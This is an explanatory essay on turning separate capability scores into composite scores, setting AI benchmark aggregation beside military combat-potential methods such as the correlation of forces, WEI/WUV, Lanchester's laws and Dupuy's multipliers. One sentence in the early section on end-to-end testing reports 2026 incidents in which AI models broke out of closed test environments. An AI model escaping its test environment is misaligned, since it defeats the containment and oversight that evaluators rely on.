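# Measuring AI capability in separate components, and when the component scores mislead

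## What it means to measure capability in parts

AI evaluators test systems to find out what they can do. They often test knowledge, coding, planning and other abilities separately, then combine the results into an overall estimate. Military analysts have long used a similar method to estimate the strength of weapons and units before battle. In both fields, the estimate is useful only to the extent that it predicts how the system or force will perform in use.

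Suppose an insurance company wants an AI model to maintain its billing software. The model must read customers' complaints, find the fault in the code, write a repair and schedule its release so that no wrong invoices go out. One model scores 90% on a knowledge test, 90% on a coding test and 75% on a planning test, beating its rivals on all three, but nobody at the company has seen it do the job. Buyers are often in this position because developers tend to introduce models with their test results. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, for example, it described the model as the state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks (standard test sets) it had tried.

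Good results of this kind do not settle the company's question. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capability index.

A system's *capability* is what it can reliably do when set to the task, so a model that refuses a request, or mistakes it for a different one, may still have the ability to fulfil it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) separates capability from performance on a particular test, because a success rate changes with the mix of easy and hard items and the capability should not. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a high jumper who clears any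 bar up to two metres. The athlete clears 75% of the bars at a meeting where a quarter are higher than that, and 50% where half are, with no change in ability. The two-metre limit, unlike either percentage, shows that a bar at 1.90 metres is within reach.

A *component* is one part of capability that evaluators test separately, and a *component score* is the number that test produces. A model's *profile* is the list of its component scores, which for the insurance company's model is 90, 90 and 75. An *aggregation rule* is a formula that turns a profile into one number, the *composite score*. If the company takes a plain average, the composite score is 85. Published indices are composite scores too. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, in the newsletter *The Batch*,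 reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 points on it, just ahead of Claude Fable 5. *Deployed performance* is how well the system does its real job, with its actual tools, users and conditions. For the insurance company, that might be the share of billing faults in its own code that the model repairs correctly over a year, working under the company's staff.

### Why evaluators test parts

The company could hand over the billing system to the AI and see how it does. This would be an *end-to-end test*, which judges the whole task by its final result. Such a test gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow and expensive, and it puts real invoices at risk. Even a year of testing might miss the most important event, such as a failure on the night a new tax rate takes effect.

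In dangerous fields, evaluators cannot test the whole task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons. Evaluators cannot let an amateur try to build one with AI help, but they can test whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. The value of such a proxy task depends on a presumed correlation between the knowledge it tests and the harm. Carter Musheno adds in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. After the incidents of 2026, in which models broke out of closed test environments, Musheno thinks evaluators should not try to reproduce these settings perfectly.

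Measuring the parts also reveals progress earlier. A model that cannot yet carry a repair through to release may already locate the fault in eight cases out of ten. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* prefers evaluations that record intermediate milestones over those that record only a pass or fail. Developers cannot run dangerous-capability tests constantly, so some set a safety buffer by choosing a pass mark that they expect a model to reach some months, or some amount of computing, before it reaches the dangerous level. This leaves time to prepare safeguards.

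Measuring capability in parts also helps diagnose failures. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a ranking by one number is easy to act on, but understanding when and why a model fails is often more important. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) groups test items that share similar conditions and looks for consistent failure across a group. One failed item proves little, because ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer may have caused it. When a model fails consistently across a group, developers can target that weakness with new training data.

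Prunty and colleagues used 19,535 test items to score six models from Google and OpenAI on eight groups of cognitive abilities. All six were strong on factual memory, language and social understanding, but weak on object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) and on reasoning about actions and their effects. A buyer who ran into one of these weaknesses could not have avoided it by switching between the two companies' tested models.

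Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system that fails on identifiable demands is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. If the billing model fails only when a fault spans several programs, the company can send those cases to a person, but if it fails at random, a person has to check everything, which removes most of the saving.

A profile can also be reused. Prunty and colleagues described the work separately from the models, using questionnaires in which 410 employees divided 100 points among the five abilities they judged most essential to each of their main activities. When a new model comes out, only its profile needs redoing.

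### Three kinds of component

Evaluators apply the word "component" to things that combine in different ways. Some components are abilities that a single task draws on together. To find a billing fault, the model has to understand the complaint, keep track of the relevant code and reason about causes. Whether strength in one ability offsets weakness in another depends on the task. In Prunty and colleagues' examples, structured planning can make up for a poor memory for things one has to do later, but excellent spatial reasoning doesn't help a driver who has never learned the movements of driving. An aggregation rule is *compensatory* if it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A *bottleneck* is a component whose weakness limits overall performance, however strong the others are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that several moderate abilities may together support effective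 action within a suitable workflow, but it also warns against inferring reliable planning or tool use from strong reasoning.

Poor work in one domain does not damage work in a separate one. If the company also wants the model to answer letters and draft contracts, a bad contract won't damage the billing code. An average makes sense here if it weights each kind of work by how much of it the company has and how important it is. A general index cannot supply those weights because every buyer's mix of work is different. The company may not need an average at all, since a score for each duty within a role would let it give one duty to a machine and leave another with the person. Prunty and colleagues interviewed experienced employees about three core duties within each role. For a senior customer service worker, these included informing customers about their rights and helping them with applications.

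Other components are successive steps of one task, each using the output of the step before. A correct repair doesn't help the customer if the release fails. CSIS compares two studies that show how much results can differ between steps. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI help had no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025 and does not rule out a small effect, but the gain in writing protocols was not evidence of a gain in laboratory work.

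The forecast from the company's three scores depends on what the scores represent. If knowledge, coding and planning were three equal domains of work, the model would handle 85% of the total. If they were three steps that must all succeed, with independent failures and no second attempts, it would finish 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 61% of jobs. If they are abilities used together, the scores alone aren't enough for a forecast, because the result depends on how much the job requires planning. The correct reading isn't clear from the name "planning", which can mean an ability used throughout a repair or a step that comes before it.

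### Three assumptions behind a composite score

A manager who trusts the score of 85 assumes that the tests measured each part correctly, that the formula reflects how the parts work together, and that the conditions of use match those of the test. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the other two are right.

A test score can misrepresent a model's capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes from cognitive science the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's mistaken beliefs because the wording of the question confused her, and a model may fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format. Conversely, if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a high score may reflect little more than memory.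 The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that success depends heavily on the examples chosen and on how the user instructs the system, which makes it particularly difficult to establish that a capability is absent.

The formula that combines component scores can mislead even when every score is right. *Measuring Lethality* (Reynolds and Watling, 2026), a study of British Army planning written for the defence institute RUSI, describes a tank made heavier by better armour and guns. A planner who works from one overall number might leave out the stronger engine to save money, expecting a proportionate loss, and end up with a tank that no one can use in battle. A plain average of knowledge, coding and planning carries the same risk if the billing model is useless without good planning.

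Prunty and colleagues let the user choose how far strengths may offset weaknesses, rather than estimating this from data. When they varied that choice and how sharply the score favours the most important abilities, on average nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise rankings among their six models stayed the same. This suggests the ranking is fairly stable, but it is little evidence that the formula is right, since all the variants could misdescribe real work in the same direction. They had also checked that their statistical model could recover known ability profiles, but they used simulated systems whose answers were generated by the same model. They leave to future work whether abilities combine in this way in real tasks.

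Brett Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes four things: the answers on the benchmark, the output of a product built on the model, the work after human review, and the practical consequences of that work. Evidence about one applies to the next only if the two match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence accounts for the difference. Sellers of legal research tools skipped this step when they relied on how their products were built to advertise them as free of hallucinations (invented content). A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

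The insurance company faces a similar gap. Its three scores describe a bare model, but the company will run the model inside a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scores could therefore understate what the model can do in use. Prunty and colleagues, who also tested bare models, point out that a program that tracks what is going on in the background would in effect supply the missing object permanence.

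### Potential, realised performance and predictive validity

Military analysts make a distinction that applies to the company's problem. *Combat potential* is a score for what a force could do, computed from its weapons and units before any battle; realised performance is what the force then does. Reynolds and Watling imagine a new rifle that raises potential lethality by 20%, but soldiers who are stressed or short of practice shoot no more accurately than before, so the force is no more lethal. They also imagine drone crews whose probability of killing infantry should be 0.2 but is actually 0.08. Analysts can then look for the cause of the shortfall, such as a delay between sighting and strike, bad weather, enemy jamming, or operators too close to the front. A composite score for an AI model likewise estimates its potential, and its realised performance is how well it does once deployed.

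*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that someone measured independently. To find it, the company could record the composite scores of twenty systems, have each system do real billing work for a month, and ask staff who do not know the scores to grade the results. If the systems with higher scores regularly did better, the score has predictive validity for that work under those conditions. Any other job would need separate evidence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests that proxy tasks meet a numerical threshold, such as an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, before researchers extend their findings to dissimilar tasks. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for, and "out-of-sample" means that researchers check it on cases they did not use to build the prediction. This threshold is modest, since a score could meet it and leave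 almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

A score can also correctly predict how systems will rank without showing whether the best of them is good enough. Hong's result could hold even if the Epoch index ranks models well. Prunty and colleagues say their own score only ranks systems for a given kind of work and doesn't give a probability of success. They recommend using it to choose which systems to pilot, much as an employer uses an aptitude test to shortlist applicants who must still complete a probationary period.

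## How armies score combat potential from weapons and units

Like the insurance company, a staff officer comparing two armies often has a profile of each side but no overall winner. Perventsev and Sokolov (1976) give an example in *Determining the Balance of Forces in Ground Forces Large Units*, which the two Soviet officers wrote for a secret military journal in 1968 and the CIA translated eight years later. One side has twice as many tanks and twice as many mortars. The other has three times as many heavy guns and more than twice as many antitank missiles, while the numbers of divisions and soldiers are nearly equal. An officer can't tell from such a list which side is stronger or by how much.

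To get a single number, analysts have to make the components *commensurable*, which means measuring them in comparable units, for example by deciding how many mortars a tank is worth.

### The correlation of forces

Soviet and Russian staffs call the result of this comparison the correlation of forces and means. *Russian Assessments and Applications of the Correlation of Forces and Means* (Reach, Kilambi and Cozad, 2020) defines it as the military balance between two opponents, whether globally, in a region or on one part of the front.

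In the simplest version, analysts give a reference weapon a value of 1 and every other weapon a *commensurability coefficient*, its worth relative to the reference. A tank they consider 70% as useful as the reference tank gets 0.7. They multiply each coefficient by the number of weapons of that type, add up the products for each side and compare the totals.

Suppose Blue has 40 tanks with a coefficient of 1.0 and 115 guns with a coefficient of 0.8. Its total is 40 + 92 = 132. Red has 150 tanks at 0.7 and 30 guns at 0.9, so its total is 105 + 27 = 132. The correlation of forces is 1:1, although Red has almost four times as many tanks.

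If the battle takes place in a forest, where tank crews cannot see far or move freely, the analysts might halve the value of every tank. If shells are scarce, they might halve the value of the guns instead. A factor that raises or lowers a score for the conditions in which the force fights is called a *situational multiplier*.

| Conditions | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground, enough shells | 132 | 132 |
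| Forest (tanks count half) | 112 | 79.5 |
| Shell shortage (guns count half) | 86 | 118.5 |

Blue leads by 1.4 to 1 in the forest, and Red leads by about the same ratio when shells are scarce. With these numbers, Blue's lead in points always equals 65 times the difference between the gun multiplier and the tank multiplier, so the armies are level only when conditions affect tanks and guns equally.

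Perventsev and Sokolov doubted that anyone could fairly say how many mortars equal an antitank missile, or how many tanks equal an aircraft, because the weapons do different jobs. They instead used a whole division as the unit of measurement, since every army had divisions and a division contained nearly every type of weapon.

The coefficients came from a mathematical model of a meeting engagement, a battle in which two advancing forces run into each other. In the model, a Soviet division fought a division from each of several NATO countries, each with its wartime weapons. A division's coefficient therefore depended on how its weapons worked together and on how the enemy could respond. The model treated poor radio communications as extra losses. Relative to a Soviet motorised rifle division, a West German motorised infantry division had a coefficient of 1.38 or 1.60, depending on its missiles,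 and a Dutch one had 0.40.

One example compares 18 Soviet divisions with eight from NATO. Fifteen of the Soviet divisions count as 1.00 each, and the three with older missiles count as 0.90 each, for a total of 17.7. NATO has two American divisions at 1.29 each, three West German at 1.38, one British at 0.97 and two Belgian at 1.20, for a total of 10.09. The Soviet advantage is 2.25 to 1 by simple count but only 1.75 to 1 after adjusting for quality.

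In a larger example, Perventsev and Sokolov also account for reinforcements. A motorised rifle division with six extra battalions of heavy guns counts as 1.33, largely because some of these guns can reach the enemy's nuclear artillery before it fires. Each side has 16 divisions of motorised or mechanised infantry, and NATO leads slightly, by 17.12 to 16.38. In tank divisions, the Soviet side leads by 12.90 to 4.11. Their general formula can add the two kinds of division together, but the example keeps them separate, so the Soviet commander still has to weigh a small deficit in infantry divisions against a threefold lead in tank divisions.

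One reply in the same journal, available in translation as the CIA's *Determining the Balance of Forces and Means*, described the single coefficient as an improvement but not a complete answer. Until then, staffs had mostly compared the two sides one branch or weapon type at a time.

Russia still uses the method. Reach and colleagues think its assessments of NATO probably rest on combat potential values from the General Staff's think tank. The think tank combines expert judgement with qualimetry, a set of techniques for expressing quality in numbers. According to the US Army article *Differences in Russian Military Planning Underscore Importance of "Thinking Red"* (Red Diamond, 2025), Russian staffs enter the results into a decision matrix to compare possible plans. They also use charts to estimate rates of advance and ammunition needs.

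### The American weapon effectiveness index

American analysts were adding up weapon scores too. Caldwell, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregated Combat Models*, a set of teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, give the general formula. If a unit has *X*₁ weapons of type 1, each with a score of *S*₁, and so on for the other types, its firepower index is

*X*₁*S*₁ + *X*₂*S*₂ + … + *Xₙ**Sₙ*

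Dividing the attacker's index by the defender's gives the force ratio. Analysts have never agreed on how to set the scores. Some relied on officers' experience, and in the 1950s analysts based part of the scores on casualty records from the Second World War and Korea.

In the 1960s, the developers of ATLAS, a simulation of theatre-wide war, tried to calculate the scores from physical data. They multiplied a weapon's daily ammunition use by the area in which each shell is lethal for artillery, or by the probability of a kill for weapons that fire at single targets. A howitzer that fires 50 shells a day, each lethal over 400 square metres, would score 20,000 square metres. A tank that fires 20 rounds a day, each with a 30% chance of a kill, would score six kills. The two scores are in different units and can't be compared directly, and analysts still had to adjust the scores by judgement.

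In the early 1970s, the US Army's analysis agency developed a more elaborate system, the weapon effectiveness index and weighted unit value, or WEI/WUV. It soon spread through the Defense Department, though its subjectivity gradually led analysts to abandon it, according to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017). Zanella (2012), in *Combat Power Analysis is Combat Power Density*, a US Army monograph, sets out the formulas. The index for one weapon is

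WEI = *c*₁ × firepower + *c*₂ × mobility + *c*₃ × survivability

where the three *c*'s are weights. To find each of the three values, analysts graded a weapon's engineering characteristics from 0 to 1, multiplied each grade by the importance of that characteristic and added the results. They divided all conventional weapons into nine categories and compared each weapon with a representative of its category. For tanks, this was the American M60A1.

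The value of a unit is

WUV = sum over all categories of (category weight × sum of (number of weapons × WEI))

Suppose the weights for firepower, mobility and survivability are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A new tank that rates 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1 relative to the M60A1 has a weapon effectiveness index (WEI) of 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.22 = 1.12. If the category weights are 100 for tanks and 90 for artillery, a unit with 50 of these tanks and 20 standard howitzers has a weighted unit value (WUV) of 50 × 1.12 × 100 + 20 × 1.0 × 90 = 7,400.

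A US armoured division in 1983 had a WUV of 47,490, and analysts used that figure as a standard measure, the armoured division equivalent. The small unit in the example comes to about 0.16 armoured division equivalents. This measure let analysts express NATO and Warsaw Pact forces on the same scale, however different their equipment.

The weights came from expert judgment. For the category weights, the Army used the Delphi technique to survey 109 field-grade officers (majors to colonels) from across NATO about the relative worth of weapons in various kinds of terrain. In this technique, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Military experts set the weights inside the WEI in the same way. The procedure reduces the influence of any one officer but doesn't check the group's opinion against the results of battles.

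Army planners later used a simpler calculator that started from whole battalions. They multiplied the number of battalions by their current strength as a percentage and by a value for the type of unit. An Apache attack helicopter battalion had a value of 5.0, and a light infantry battalion had 0.4. Zanella asks whether the helicopter battalion is really 12.5 times as effective as the infantry battalion when the mission is to seize and hold ground in dense jungle.

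Planners compared the resulting ratio with rules of thumb. They looked for 3:1 to attack a prepared position and 2.5:1 to attack a hastily prepared one, while a force that only had to delay the enemy could manage with 1:6. The ratio helped planners judge which missions a force could attempt, but they still had to work out how to conduct them.

All these sums are compensatory, so a large enough force of nothing but infantry can equal an armoured division on paper. As Caldwell and colleagues point out, a score of 100 points counts the same whether or not the force is balanced. The sums are also linear, so the thousandth tank adds as much as the first. Linear sums therefore leave out both the minimum size a unit needs to be effective and the point at which more of the same weapon becomes a burden.

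### Lanchester's square law

Adding scores also conflicts with the best-known mathematical model of combat. In 1914, the British engineer F. W. Lanchester wanted to show why concentrating forces is an advantage. He reasoned that in ancient battles, each soldier could fight only one opponent at a time. If 200 soldiers met 100 equally good ones, half of the larger force had to wait. By the time the smaller force was gone, each side had lost 100.

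With modern weapons, many soldiers can fire at the same target. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers on the two sides, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. Each side then loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, side A will have soldiers left when side B has none. A force's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers. Caldwell and colleagues calculate that under this law, 200 soldiers who fight 100 equally good ones lose 27, while 500 soldiers who fight the same 100 lose only 10.

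A force of 100 units with quality 1 and a force of 50 units with quality 2 both score 100 if an analyst adds up the unit scores. Under the square law, the larger force has a strength of 1 × 100² = 10,000 and the smaller one 2 × 50² = 5,000, so the larger force is twice as strong.

The larger force wins because it loses firepower more slowly. At first, both sides destroy enemy units equally fast. Once each has lost ten units, the larger force has 90 units of firepower left and the smaller has 40 × 2 = 80. The gap keeps growing, and when the smaller force is gone, about 71 of the larger force's 100 units remain. The 50 units would need a quality of 4 instead of 2 to fight on equal terms.

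This result depends on defining quality as only the rate at which a unit destroys enemies. If the 50 better units are also twice as hard to destroy, fighting strength becomes lethality × toughness × numbers squared. The smaller force then has 2 × 2 × 50² = 10,000, and the two forces are equal, just as they are when their scores are added. A score that covers both firepower and survivability, as the WEI does, may therefore come closer to the law than a score for firepower alone, although the WEI adds the two qualities and the law multiplies them.

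Adding also works when soldiers fire into an area without seeing their targets, as artillery often does. Losses then depend on both the number of guns firing and the number of targets in the area. Under this *linear law*, fighting strength is quality times numbers, so the 100 units and the 50 better ones are equal again.

In *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Davis (1995) warns against putting composite scores into Lanchester's equations without great care. Lanchester meant *A* and *B* to be counts of soldiers or tanks. Squaring the composite score of 100 in the first example squares quality along with numbers, and gives a tie where the law predicts a clear winner. Davis considers it cleaner to put differences in quality into the rates *a* and *b* and keep *A* and *B* as counts.

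Under the 3:1 rule, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength just to break even. By the square law, this means each defender must be destroying enemies nine times as fast as each attacker. Davis accepts the rule only when the two sides are equally competent, the attack is head-on, and the defender has prepared positions in good defensive terrain.

Even where the 3:1 rule holds locally, it may not hold for the whole war. Davis divides a theatre into separate sectors and assumes that the square law and the 3:1 rule apply in each. The attacker can concentrate on a few main sectors and tie down the defenders elsewhere with feints, so it typically breaks even across the whole theatre at about 1.5:1. The right ratio thus depends on how commanders distribute their forces and hold back reserves, which the weapons' scores don't measure.

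Davis thinks the simple equations poorly describe most real combat, where terrain, preparation and the intensity of fighting keep changing. They still help explain why an extra unit can be worth more than its own score.

### Scoring a weapon by what it can destroy

A weapon effectiveness index (WEI) stays the same regardless of the enemy's forces. This is a weakness, because an antitank missile is worth little against an army without tanks. RAND's *Cutting Some Trees to See the Forest*, a mathematical study of aggregation in Lanchester models, concludes that a score should account for the opponent's specific capabilities.

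The potential-antipotential method, which analysts also call the eigenvalue method, does this with a single principle: a weapon's value is proportional to the value of the enemy weapons that it destroys in a given time. For each Blue weapon,

*c* × value of the Blue weapon = sum of (Red weapons of each type it kills per day × value of that type)

The same equation applies to Red's weapons, with a separate constant. The definition is circular because Blue's and Red's values depend on each other, but it has a solution, as a small example shows.

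| Weapon | Kills per day | Value destroyed per day | Score within its own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue gun | 0.1 armoured cars, 0.1 tanks | 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4 | 1 |
| Blue tank | 0.5 armoured cars, 0.1 tanks | 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 | 2 |
| Red armoured car | 0.1 guns, 0.05 tanks | 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.2 | 1 |
| Red tank | 0.2 guns, 0.2 tanks | 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 | 3 |

An analyst can find these scores by starting with a guess and repeatedly recalculating each side's scores from the other's. If both types of Red weapon count as 1, a Blue tank is worth three Blue guns, because it makes 0.6 kills a day and a gun makes 0.2. Using those Blue scores, a Red tank is worth 3.2 armoured cars. Using that Red score, a Blue tank falls to 1.95 guns, because most of its kills are armoured cars. After a few more rounds, a Blue tank settles at 2 guns and a Red tank at 3 armoured cars.

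The scores are an *eigenvector* of the product of the two kill-rate tables, which means that multiplying the scores by that product leaves their proportions unchanged. Caldwell and colleagues note that a theorem by Frobenius guarantees a solution without negative scores.

The equations fix the ratios between weapons on the same side but not between the two sides. If analysts doubled all of Red's scores, the equations would still hold, but Red's total would double. The analysts therefore need a further convention. In IDAGAM, the first simulation to use the method, they set the score of one major weapon to 1 and required the constant *c* to be the same for both sides. With the Blue gun at 1, a Red tank is then worth about 2.1 Blue guns.

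The kill rates usually come from a more detailed simulation of individual weapons, so the scores hold only for one scenario. If the enemy's mix of weapons changes, the scores change too, and IDAGAM recalculates them for every day of the war. Small changes in the kill rates can change the results a lot, and sometimes a major weapon ends up with a score of zero. Analysts then multiply each score by the number of weapons of that type and add up the products, as before. The method improves the estimates of how much each weapon is worth relative to the others, but the sum still lets a surplus of one weapon make up for a shortage of another.

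### Dupuy's multipliers

Trevor N. Dupuy, a US Army colonel and military historian, based his scores on records of past battles. *Consistent Scoring of Weapons and Aggregation of Forces* (Taylor, 1997) describes the calculation in three stages.

Dupuy started with the theoretical lethality of each weapon. He divided it by a factor for how widely troops spread out in that period, because a shell kills fewer soldiers when they stand further apart. He used the same factor for both sides in a battle, so it didn't change the ratio of their scores.

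He then combined these scores with the number of weapons and with conditions such as terrain and weather to get the *force strength*. Beyond a certain point, additional antitank weapons, air defence and air support counted for less. If an enemy's armour was worth 50 points and a force had 80 points of antitank weapons, the first 50 might count in full and the other 30 at half value, for a total of 65. This limited how much a force could raise its score by bringing more antitank weapons than there were tanks to shoot at, and kept aircraft from counting as a complete substitute for ground forces.

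Finally, Dupuy adjusted the force strength for the circumstances of the battle and for the quality of the troops:

combat power = force strength × operational factors × combat effectiveness value

The operational factors include mobility, whether the force is attacking or defending, and surprise. The Dupuy Institute (2016), which continues this research, describes three levels of surprise in the models, whose effect fades over three days. The *combat effectiveness value* represents human factors such as leadership, training and morale. Dupuy estimated it by comparing how well an army did in past battles with how well it should have done given its strength and circumstances. An analyst has no such record for an army that has not fought recently.

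In the two-force example, Blue and Red both have a strength of 132. Suppose Blue is defending prepared positions, which multiplies its strength by 1.5, and Red has better troops, which multiplies its strength by 1.2. Blue then has a combat power of 198 and Red 158.4, a ratio of 1.25 to 1 in Blue's favor.

An analyst who uses unadjusted scores allows for the defender's advantage by requiring a higher ratio of attacker to defender, such as 3:1. Dupuy included the advantage in the score, so that two sides with equal combat power should break even.

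### Situational Force Scoring

In *Situational Force Scoring*, Allen (1992) developed another method at RAND for cases in which a plain sum hides a missing or unbalanced mix of arms. In the two-force example, both armies total 132, but the totals don't show that neither has any infantry. Allen's method has four stages.

The first step adjusts the strength of each type of weapon for the situation, because infantry, armour and artillery each do better in some kinds of terrain and battle than in others. Halving the tanks' value in the forest was a crude version of this.

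The analyst then adjusts the strength of the whole force for its mix of weapons. Armour without enough infantry, for example, is less effective than its own score indicates. The adjustment also depends on the enemy's weapons, so a shortage of antitank weapons matters more when the enemy has many tanks.

The third stage is the combat assessment, in which the analyst turns the adjusted force ratio into losses. The formulas in RAND's simulations are a compromise between Lanchester's two laws. If the force ratio doubles in the attacker's favour, the attacker's percentage losses relative to the defender's halve under the linear law and fall to a quarter under the square law. They fall to about a third in the formulas that Davis quotes from Allen. RAND based these formulas on a loose fit to historical data and on approximate theoretical arguments.

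The last stage distributes the losses among the types of weapon, so that the model can reassess the mix for the next phase of the battle. Allen also offers optional adjustments, such as one for a commander who holds back scarce weapons to protect them, which makes the force less effective. The correction factors come from expert judgement, as the weights in WEI/WUV did, but there are many more of them.

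Some adjustments don't let a high value on one factor make up for a low value on another. ATLAS works out one percentage for a division's casualties and another for its supplies, then multiplies the division's score by the lower of the two. A division at 90% for casualties and 40% for supplies therefore keeps 40% of its score.

### Keeping scores and forecasts consistent

To forecast a battle from a force ratio, analysts must connect the ratio with results such as casualties per day or miles gained. In the ATLAS tables, an armoured division with a force ratio of 3:1 in open country advances 3.1 miles a day against a prepared position and 8.9 miles a day when both sides are on the move. The original casualty rates came from 37 battles between divisions in the Second World War and Korea, and the developers smoothed and extended these rates to fill 160 entries.

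Taylor argues that such tables are valid only with the scoring method used to build them. Suppose analysts calculate a ratio of 2:1 for a past battle and record its losses under 2:1. If a different method gives 3:1 for the same battle, anyone who uses that method with the old table will look up the wrong losses, even if the new scores are better.

TACWAR, a simulation that the US Joint Staff used in the 1990s, combined scores from the eigenvalue method with casualty curves like those in ATLAS, which analysts had developed with different scores. Taylor raises the same objection to Situational Force Scoring, in which RAND had replaced one set of weapon scores with another without changing the rest of the method. To use new scores properly, analysts would have to recalculate every force ratio from the historical battles and redraw the curves.

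## How well military scores have predicted outcomes

In his reply to Perventsev and Sokolov, which the CIA translated, Colonel I. Shcherbakov objected that one coefficient for a whole division gives credit for weapons with different purposes. The West German motorised infantry division owed its high coefficient partly to six launchers for Honest John rockets, which can strike far behind the front, and partly to its many antitank weapons, which defend it at close range. The antitank weapons raise its score even for a battle in which the Soviet side sends no tanks.

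Shcherbakov also thought that commanders could not plan with a single number, because they can't see from it where their own force is weak or which weapons would let them overcome an enemy's advantage. Shcherbakov wanted the calculation to depend on the mission. If the task is to stop a tank counterattack, for example, it should centre on antitank weapons. Coefficients were acceptable for weapons that do related jobs. For whole forces, one option was to count how many standard targets, such as battalions or missile launchers, each side could destroy, and then recalculate both sides' strength after those losses. Shcherbakov cites no battle in which the single coefficient failed, so the objection rests on reasoning about what commanders need.

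### Strength depends on the opponent

RAND argues that scores should reflect the opponent, for whole armies as well as single weapons. An advanced armoured force may be worth little in a jungle, or against an enemy whose aircraft it cannot stop. Cold War analysts could assume a fixed opponent, since they nearly always had the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe in mind. The same scores became doubtful once the enemy could be almost anyone. In the 1991 Gulf War, Soviet tanks with Iraqi crews were less lethal than they might have been with trained Soviet or East German crews.

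RAND's clearest example comes from a late-1980s debate over whether tactical aircraft made the balance in Europe more stable. Suppose an attacker has 150 points of ground forces, the defender has 100, and their air forces are equal. If an analyst assumes that each air force destroys 50 points of enemy ground forces, the ratio rises from 1.5:1 to 2:1, and the aircraft seem to help the attacker. If the analyst instead adds 50 points of firepower to each side, the ratio falls to 200:150, or 1.33:1, and they seem to help the defender. The analyst can't choose between the two calculations from the totals alone, because the totals no longer show what the aircraft do.

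RAND also found that, under Lanchester's square law, two weapons can share a score only if one is the same multiple as effective as the other against everything the enemy has. If a new launcher is twice as effective as an old one against tanks, guns and helicopters alike, it can count as two old launchers. If it is three times as effective against tanks but no better against helicopters, it counts as three old launchers against an army of tanks, one against an army of helicopters, and something in between against a mixture. An analyst can use the total score to calculate how many of each launcher survive only if the ratio between their vulnerabilities is also fixed.

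RAND argues that fixed scores need strict conditions even in the simple square-law model, which it doesn't claim describes real combat. It also doesn't conclude that more detailed models are always better. Historical records often give only an army's total losses. Analysts can check a simple model against these totals, but a detailed model may rest on several untested assumptions.

### The base of sand

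Critics inside the profession had long complained that analysts did too little of this checking. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) recounts that a RAND analyst called in 1975 for a major shift of talent from building models to basic empirical work, including operational tests.

*The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) is the best-known version of the complaint. The white paper grew out of a workshop of scientists and analysts who had all built or used military models. Davis and Blumenthal called the US Defense Department's approach to combat models fatally flawed. They wrote that the department was becoming critically dependent on the models and was working hard to connect them to one another, but showed far too little interest in whether the lessons from them were valid. Developers seldom evaluated the models well, and users were often confused about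 what the models assumed.

They proposed an Office of Military Science to sponsor historical research, compare models and publish disagreements about the results. They did not want the office to certify models centrally, because a model that suits one study may not suit another. They also questioned the word "validation", which might suggest more certainty than is possible in the study of war. They thought models were better for setting out what people know and exploring possibilities than for producing answers. The paper draws on its contributors' experience and does not test any score against battles, so it is stronger evidence that the models lacked support than that their forecasts were wrong.

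The dispute continued for decades. In 2018, Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer published an article in the journal *Phalanx*, partly to rebut what the Dupuy Institute had written about the problem the year before.

In the 1990s, the Dupuy Institute ran a battle model on battalion-level engagements from the First World War, the Second World War and later conflicts. In the first run, both sides had the same combat effectiveness value, Dupuy's factor for leadership, training and morale. The analysts used the result to work out what the value should have been, then ran the battle again with that value. Only the first run tests prediction, because the second uses a value derived from the battle it is supposed to predict. To test the whole formula, analysts would have to estimate the value from an army's earlier battles.

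### The national capability index

Political scientists have more cases, because they score whole countries and study disputes as well as wars. Their standard score is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). *The Balance of Power and War*, a teaching chapter on conflict data, explains that CINC combines a country's shares of six world totals. The score is the simple average of these shares, as in this invented example.

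| Component | Country A's share of the world total | Country B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 2% | 8% |
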